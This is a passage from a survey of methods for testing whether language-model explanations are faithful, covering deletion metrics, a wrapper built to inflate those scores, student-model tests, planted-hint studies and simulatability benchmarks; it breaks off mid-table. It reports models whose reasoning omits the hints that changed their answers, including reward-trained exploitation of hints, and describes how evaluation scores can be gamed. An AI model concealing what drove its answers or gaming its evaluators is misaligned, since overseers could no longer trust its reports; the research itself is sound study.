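Training on incomplete inputs also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues used random search, which tests many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, this search found small sets of words that left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full pair did, with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points. The models trained on incomplete inputs lost an average of 15.4 points of confidence. On BoolQ, the training lowered comprehensiveness from 55.8 to 31.6 points. The ordinary models' good scores seem to have depended partly on their erratic responses to fragments, though the retrained models may also have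 learned to use the words differently.

Random search beat most of the established explanation methods on sufficiency. Only another search method, designed by Hase and colleagues, consistently beat it. A set of words can therefore score well because someone searched for a high score, even if the words make little sense as an explanation.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far someone could exploit these fragments deliberately. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Their method adds a wrapper around an existing classifier:

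1. An ordinary BERT classifier predicts a label, and an explanation method highlights 10% of the tokens.
2. A second BERT model, the case detector, learns to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. For the two kinds of fragment, it also learns to identify the label the classifier predicted for the complete text. With two labels, this makes five cases.
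3. If the input is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so the prediction and highlights stay the same.
4. If the input contains only highlighted words, the wrapper gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
5. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In their example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "I like this movie. The acting is great." Without the highlighted words, the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this prediction.

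Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets: Movies, BoolQ, Evidence Inference, FEVER and MultiRC. The table shows scores on Movies and BoolQ before and after adding the wrapper. Integrated gradients estimates each word's contribution by tracking how the output changes between a blank input and the real one. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps ERASER's convention that lower is better.

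| Dataset | Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Movies | Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Movies | Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
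| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| BoolQ | Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score for predicting labels stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 and 0.20, because the classifier was already confident when it saw only the highlighted words. The two rows for random words are identical, so one may be a copying error, but the other rows show the same effect.

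Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals the probability with only the highlighted words minus the probability without them. This difference can't exceed 1, a limit the wrapper reached with LIME on BoolQ.

The wrapper was less precise on some other datasets. The case detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%, and it sometimes misclassified a complete text as a fragment. As a result, F1 fell by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC and 1.5 on FEVER.

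The experiment shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can improve a lot without any improvement in the explanations. With the wrapper, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 on Movies, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it. People want to learn from an explanation how the model handles complete reviews, and the wrapper doesn't change that. This is true even if the wrapped system counts as a new model and the scores correctly describe its behaviour on fragments.

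This trick makes the scores unsafe to use for a leaderboard or as a training target, where people have a reason to raise them. It doesn't mean that published scores are generally inflated, because it takes deliberate work and a separate detector for each classifier and highlighting method. Training the classifier on incomplete inputs would not prevent the trick, since someone could add the same wrapper afterwards.

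Hsia and colleagues also gamed a proposed alternative, EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). EVAL-X addresses label leakage in systems where one network selects words and another predicts the label from them. The first network could select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, and the second could learn this code. DeYoung and colleagues nonetheless treat such systems as faithful by design, because the second network receives only the selected words. To avoid the leakage, EVAL-X gives the selected words to a separate evaluator, trained on inputs with random parts missing, which shouldn't have learned any such code.

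To get past this check, Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and selected the ten words in the review most strongly associated with that label in the training data. The evaluator got 83.7% of the labels right from these words, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to pass the check. Some of the words may have been good evidence for the label, but the procedure did not test whether the classifier had used them.

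### Teaching a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed a test that avoids running the original model on fragments. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. It gets the teacher's highlights during training, but only new, complete inputs at test time. If the highlights were informative, the student should imitate the teacher better than a student trained without them. In simulator metrics for written explanations, by contrast, the simulator usually receives the explanation at test time, which is why label leakage affects those metrics so much.

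The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven highlighting methods, random highlighting, and a simple code that highlighted the first 10% of the words for a positive prediction and the next 10% for a negative one. The table shows how often two of the students matched the teacher. The BERT student learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words, while the LSTM student learned to predict the highlights as an extra task.

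| Highlights seen in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The position code misled the BERT student, as Pruthi and colleagues intended. They concluded that their test resists this kind of gaming, but the LSTM student is an exception. The code raised the LSTM's accuracy by 6.3 points, more than LIME did. Even random words helped, so some of the benefit must have come from the extra training task. With 8,000 reviews, the code's advantage over no highlights shrank to 0.6 points, while attention still had an advantage of 3.2 points. A fair test should therefore compare highlights with random ones as well as with none.

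The student test also ranked the methods differently from ERASER. LIME came first on ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores but was among the least useful for teaching the student. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME builds its explanations from the model's responses to incomplete sentences, the same kind of input that ERASER uses for scoring.

As with the simulator metrics, the fact that highlights help a student doesn't show that they are faithful. The teacher was usually right, so any highlights that taught the student to recognise sentiment would help it match the teacher. For example, when a student learned to predict human labels from 600 reviews, human highlights raised its score from 75.5% to 81.5%. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimised explanations for teaching. Its explanations helped students more than those from earlier methods and looked more like human explanations.

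Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with people. Thirty crowd workers each saw 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after attention's and 75% after random ones. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which highlights help people.

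### Comparing highlights with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) instead keeps the deletion test and adds a control, comparing each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. Both inputs are fragments, so a method gets no credit for confidence that any fragment would produce. *ICE* also tests an alternative to deletion, called retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with words from other examples, avoiding words that indicate a label.

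For each set, they measure how much of the model's confidence remains when it keeps only those words:

retention = (p with the kept words − p with empty input) / (p with full input − p with empty input)

Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" highlighted. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 for the two words alone and 0.50 for an empty input. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random sets, the explanation has a *win rate* of 92%. With retrieval infill, the probability for the two words falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

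Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and a gradient-based method on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were short and long film reviews, news topics and e-SNLI. In 18 of the 56 English deletion settings, the highlights had a win rate below 50%, so they did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used the gradient-based method, which sometimes highlighted the word "a" and ignored the adjectives.

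ERASER's experiments also included random baselines, but only as averages for each dataset. ICE compares every explanation with its own random sets, which makes it easier to find methods that systematically select the wrong words. Still, nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. The published 95% interval for a win rate of 34.2% in another setting extends about 5.5 points either side, so many of the nine could be due to chance. The lowest win rate, 29.5% for GPT-2 with gradients on e-SNLI, is much harder to attribute to chance.

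Switching between deletion and infill moved five of the 28 attention settings across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. For example, attention highlights for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model to handle altered inputs, which makes the inputs more familiar but means testing a changed model.

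Basu and Chakraborty also compared three models' highlights with the human highlights in e-SNLI. Agreement with the human highlights had almost no correlation with the win rate (−0.02 to 0.03). The samples of 351 to 493 items were too small to rule out a weak relationship, and noise in individual win rates could hide one. Still, the result doesn't support using human agreement as a substitute for testing the model.

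ICE still leaves some opportunity for gaming. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would probably gain little from random highlights, because the comparison sets would look the same to its detector. But a wrapper whose detector could tell real highlights from random words might still win almost every comparison. Basu and Chakraborty don't report testing this.

### Written explanations

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't transfer directly to a written explanation. "The girl is a person near the pond" contains words and a relation that aren't in the input, so the explanation can't be deleted from the input. Deleting the words they share would test whether those words mattered, but not whether the model used the relation between them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adapts both measures to written explanations about images, but any adaptation requires deciding which parts of the input a sentence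 refers to.

The finding about human agreement also applies to written explanations, as does the need for a matched control, such as the swapped explanations that Kumar and Talukdar used. The student test could also work with written explanations if the student saw them only in training.

The Goodhart result is a warning for explanations of any form, because a model that can recognise the altered inputs used in a faithfulness test can behave differently on them. Evaluators therefore need to check the faithfulness measures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing models so that one of two written explanations should be more faithful, then counting how often each measure scores that explanation higher.

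Researchers can use deletion to test reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On short film reviews, the answer changed 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% of the time for o4-mini. They concluded that GPT-5.4's reasoning was decorative and o4-mini's was genuine.

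Both conclusions are doubtful. GPT-5.4 may have used a sentence whose content the other sentences repeated. When given a single sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the task's two labels would match it about half the time. Many of its responses to the altered reasoning may have contained no usable answer, which would be another case of the unfamiliar-input problem.

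Deleting sentences also can't test an explanation that a model writes after its answer, since that text had no part in producing the answer.

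## Planted hints: testing whether the stated reason was the real one

Researchers can test an explanation written after the answer by adding something to the input that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this method. In one version, the model received worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always "A", followed by a new question. If the pattern changed the model's answer to A, a faithful explanation would mention the pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that cues of this kind regularly changed answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and that the explanations did not mention them.

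A row of correct As is an annotation artefact that researchers create on purpose. In an ordinary dataset, it is hard to tell which answers came from an artefact, as in the pond example. With a planted cue, researchers can compare the answers with and without it to find the ones it changed. They can then check how often the explanations for those answers reveal the shortcut.

Some cues may be too subtle for this to be a fair test. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out that a model may not recognise a pattern such as repeated As, and argue that it then shouldn't be expected to mention it. An explanation that omits the pattern still misreports what led to the answer, but the omission is not evidence of concealment.

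### Hints for reasoning models

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) later tested *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models probably didn't leave it out for lack of space. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made the models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

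Young used the same six categories to test 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the reasoning for each influenced case and judges whether it depended on the hint.

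The score is

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

If a hint changes 50 of 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The calculation excludes the 150 answers that the hint didn't change.

Young's second scoring method used a keyword search to accept any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "professor said", and a panel of three other models to judge the rest. The table shows the five hints that added text.

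| What the hint claimed | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, judged by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
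| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword rule and Sonnet's judgements differ most on the professor hint. By the keyword rule, the reasoning nearly always acknowledged the professor's opinion, but Sonnet classified it as depending on that opinion only about half the time. A model might mention the professor's opinion, then write an independent argument for the same option, so the reader learns that the hint was there but not that it changed the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) deals with this by sorting reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it.

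The scoring method also changes how the models compare:

| Model | Keywords and panel | Judged by Sonnet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% | 23.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 18.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 10.2 |
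| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 7.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 6.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first when acknowledgements are counted by keywords and seventh when Sonnet judges them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study but 39% in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the rule for counting acknowledgements.

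Some of the influenced cases may also be unrelated to the hint. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it between runs, and with three other options, a random change will land on the hinted one a third of the time. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to position A, yet 186 answers changed to that option. If the hint about an earlier conversation had the same number of unrelated changes, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. This might partly explain why that hint had the lowest acknowledgement rate.

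*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, then adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Users often see only the final response, not the reasoning. In a rough keyword count across Young's 12 models, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so many responses may have contained little explanation.

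Reasoning models seem to mention planted cues more often than other models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models mentioned them 59% of the time and other models 7%. But the paper's results suggest that this advantage may not extend to natural biases. It compared two models built from the same base model, one trained for reasoning. The reasoning model had an unmentioned bias towards female job applicants, while the other had one towards formal writing. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that mentions planted cues will also mention artefacts already in a dataset.

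Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found models that seemed to lean towards "yes" or "no" on ordinary questions and then wrote reasons to fit. The rate was as high as 13% in one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Those two models' explanations were unfaithful much more often with planted hints, so the hint test doesn't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in normal use.

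### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so an explanation may leave out the hint and still be accurate about the rest.

They tested three small models with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers omitted the hint. They then generated up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention it:

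faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of responses that changed to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With a hint from a professor, the score for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in data tags or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference.

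Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, a model can score high at *k* = 16 even if each response is unlikely to mention the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to every question would score 0.89, but someone who read one response would usually see no mention of the hint.

An incomplete explanation can be as unhelpful as a false one for detecting artefacts. If the word "nobody" decided the label in the pond example, an explanation that mentions only the girl hides the problem, even if the girl also had some influence.

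### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, used a much smaller planted cue. They inserted one or more consecutive words into the input and kept the cases where the model's answer changed. If the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. After the researchers change "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model outputs contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

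The researchers trained a T5 model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four T5-based systems that generate answers and explanations. For one system on e-SNLI, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67.3% of the items, and the explanation did not mention the insertion in 55.0% of those cases, giving an overall unfaithfulness rate of 37.0%. The highest rates on the other datasets were 59.0% on CoS-E and 51.9% on ComVE, where the task is to choose which of two sentences violates common sense.

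These percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful overall. Atanasova and colleagues note that a longer search would find more insertions and could raise the score. They also acknowledge that an insertion might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to other words. They checked 100 items per model by hand and found no explanations that paraphrased the inserted words, so the simple word search seems to have been accurate.

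Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. For one neutral pair, the model's explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned its two halves into a new premise and hypothesis, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model labelled them entailment, which contradicted its explanation. Across the four systems, such contradictions occurred for 7.7% to 9.7% of all e-SNLI items. The method could reconstruct an input for only about 40% to 45% of the items, because it depends on e-SNLI's templates.

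### Repeating the whole input

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that a model can easily pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The explanation then always mentions the inserted word, so the model scores 0% unfaithful. The test also counts only insertions that change the answer. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may count, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

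Their version checks whether explanations mention a word more often when it has a larger effect. They measure the effect as

TVD = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of label *x* before and after the insertion. For example, a premise describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowers the probability of neutral from 75.0% to 4.9% and raises the probability of contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%. The probability of entailment stays at 0.1%, so the effect is (0.701 + 0.708)/2, or about 0.70. The new explanation is "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is poor, but the explanation includes the word that changed the answer.

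The score, called the correlational counterfactual test, is the correlation between the size of the effect and whether the explanation mentions the word. Suppose four insertions have effects of 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, and the first two change the answer. The scores below are for this invented case:

| Insertions the explanations mention | Original test: unfaithful | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
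| First and second | 0% | 0.96 |
| First and third | 50% | 0.25 |
| All four | 0% | Undefined |

Repeating the input no longer earns a perfect score, because a correlation requires some insertions to go unmentioned.

The change matters in practice, as the next table shows for the largest Llama 2 model. The model wrote its explanations after answering and had 20 human-written examples to imitate.

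| Dataset | Original test: unfaithful | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

The new score is harder to game, but a model might still do well without any information about its own processing. Unusual or important-looking words probably change answers more often, so a model that tended to comment on such words could get a positive correlation. The score also depends only on whether the word appears in the explanation, not on whether the explanation makes sense.

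*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures the effect of whole concepts instead of single words. On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 90% interval for GPT-4o, for example, is 0.24 to 0.86.

Another approach uses the explanation to choose what to insert. When a model says it rejected an option because some fact was missing, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) supplies that fact and checks whether the choice changes. As a control, it inserts distracting text of the same length. Repeating the input would not help a model pass this test, because it must change its choice when the missing fact appears.

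### Consistency or inner workings?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could use one process to choose its answer and an unrelated one to write a matching explanation, and no comparison of outputs would reveal this.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how each input word affects the answer with how it affects the explanation. It uses *Shapley values*, which divide a change in probability among the words that caused it. A word's Shapley value is its average effect when added to different combinations of the other words.

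Suppose a model's probability of "contradiction" for the pond pair depends on just two words. In this invented case, the probability is 0.33 with both words hidden, 0.83 with only "nobody" visible, 0.37 with only "girl" visible, and 0.90 with both. The Shapley values are

nobody: ½ [(0.83 − 0.33) + (0.90 − 0.37)] = 0.515

girl: ½ [(0.37 − 0.33) + (0.90 − 0.83)] = 0.055

Together they account for the full increase of 0.57. CC-SHAP repeats the calculation for each word of the explanation and compares the contributions to the explanation with those to the answer on a scale from −1 to 1. If the model wrote "The girl is a person near the pond", the word "girl" would probably contribute much more to the explanation than it did to the answer, and the score would be low.

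With CC-SHAP, even a faithful explanation's input contributions may not closely match the answer's, because an explanation that contains the word "girl" will naturally depend on "girl" in the input. Calculating the contributions also involves hiding words, which gives the model the same kind of unfamiliar fragments that make ERASER's scores hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a step towards measuring faithfulness and count it as a consistency measure too.

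Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input does reveal something about a model's real decision process. If adding "joyous" changes the output, the answer depended on that word in that context, whatever happened inside the model. Researchers can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model does not guarantee accuracy either. They cite a method for finding a model's knowledge in its internal activity, which later turned out to often pick up unrelated features.

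The two positions are closer than they seem, because Parcalabescu and Frank accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. A behavioural test can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but it cannot prove that one is faithful. In a planted-hint test, a failure shows that the explanation left out something that helped decide the answer.

### Predicting answers to new questions

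Simulatability tests can avoid much of the label leakage that affects LAS by having the simulator predict the model's answer to a new question.

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this purpose from yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and power-seeking by AI. They avoided questions with objectively correct answers because a general lesson on the subject could help someone predict a competent model's answers without teaching them anything about the model. They generated the questions from templates with five changeable phrases, and the test questions included phrases that didn't appear in the training questions.

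The predictor was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw ten similar training questions with the model's answers and the explanations for those answers. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself, which rules out ordinary label leakage. It then predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes". The error measure was

KL = y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

Here *y* is the model's actual probability of "yes" and *ŷ* is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. With natural logarithms, predicting 60% when the true figure is 80% gives about 0.09, which is close to the average errors for the two models in the benchmark:

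| Explanations given to GPT-4 | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar questions with different answers | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's written explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the methods helped consistently. Vicuna's written explanations appear to have made predictions worse, but this came mostly from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

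GPT-4 could use good explanations when it had them. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, describing the formula's behaviour in words reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving its exact weights reduced the error to 0.16. Ten human predictors working on five of the topics also did no better overall with explanations from the real models. The results were probably poor because the two small models explained themselves badly, or because ten similar questions with answers already contained most of the useful information.

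### Later results are better

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped much more. Hong and Roth altered StrategyQA questions, for example changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. Two model judges predicted how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 would answer the altered questions, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. They also helped people. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards.

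That last result did not hold in a second experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). After three models had each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, GPT-5 mini predicted how they would answer a second question about it. Reasoning written before the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Simply quoting the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised it by 10 to 17.

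Much of this gain probably came from information about the passage. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other models. Even though the second question is new, the reasoning sometimes almost gives away its answer, which is close to label leakage. In one example, the second question is about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The judge correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer.

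*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this alternative on more recent models. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, most of them about people, such as patients who might have heart disease. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five predictor models saw a model's answer to the first case, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to the second. The main measure was

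normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%. All 18 models had positive normalised gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%, and their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The researchers tested whether any explanation would have worked as well by substituting one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains.

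| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, which is evidence that they contain some information about the particular model. But the substitutes, which came from other models, achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why a model might give that answer, and another model can write one without access to the first model's processing.

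Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation was plausible and led every predictor to the wrong answer.

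*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this method will remain useful longer than planted hints, because a hint test provides no information about a model that ignores hints. But not all models ignore hints yet. In Young's 2026 experiment, hints changed an average of 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. Hint tests can also check whether a model mentions a shortcut it used. The newer method doesn't show this, because it measures average usefulness in ordinary cases.

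### Do the measures agree?

Parcalabescu and Frank were the first to run several of these tests on the same models and data, using 11 language models and five tasks. The results differed widely. CC-SHAP agreed most with the word-insertion test, although the two work in very different ways.

Zaman and Srivastava applied two other measures to explanations that had failed the hint test. The first replaces the written reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. The second trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time and checks whether that changes the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations that the second measure could assess passed it, on every dataset and with every hint. Gemma 3 4B tended to do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

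These results don't contradict the hint test. A hint might lead a model to write a misleading argument, which might then produce the answer. Removing the argument would change the answer, showing that the written reasoning affects it, but the explanation still wouldn't mention the hint. Researchers therefore need separate measures for whether the written reasoning affects the answer and whether it reveals a shortcut.

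Even measures with the same purpose can disagree. Young reports that the overall acknowledgement rate varied by 12.9 points depending on which automatic judge classified the same 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer. On the professor hints, Cohen's kappa between judges was as low as 0.06, barely above chance agreement.

The choice of faithfulness measure also affects how much explanations help when they are used as examples in a prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to select models' explanations for this purpose, and the measures often disagreed substantially about which explanations were faithful. Selecting the explanations rated most faithful improved accuracy slightly on average, but reduced it for some combinations of measure, task and model.

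Small differences in faithfulness are therefore hard to interpret. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used a planted-cue test and CC-SHAP to study the effect of compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely. Faithfulness fell by at most 3.9% on average. Changing the judge or rewording the hint made a much larger difference in Young's results.

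## Rubrics, proof marking and model judges

Most benchmarks that score written explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they need a grader that can handle thousands of texts. The cheapest method is to compare each explanation with a human-written one.

### Matching a reference text

BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that a text shares with a reference text:

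BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the text's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The factor b penalises texts shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference for the pond example is "The girl is a person, and she is near the pond". Two other explanations would score as follows:

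| Explanation | Correct? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
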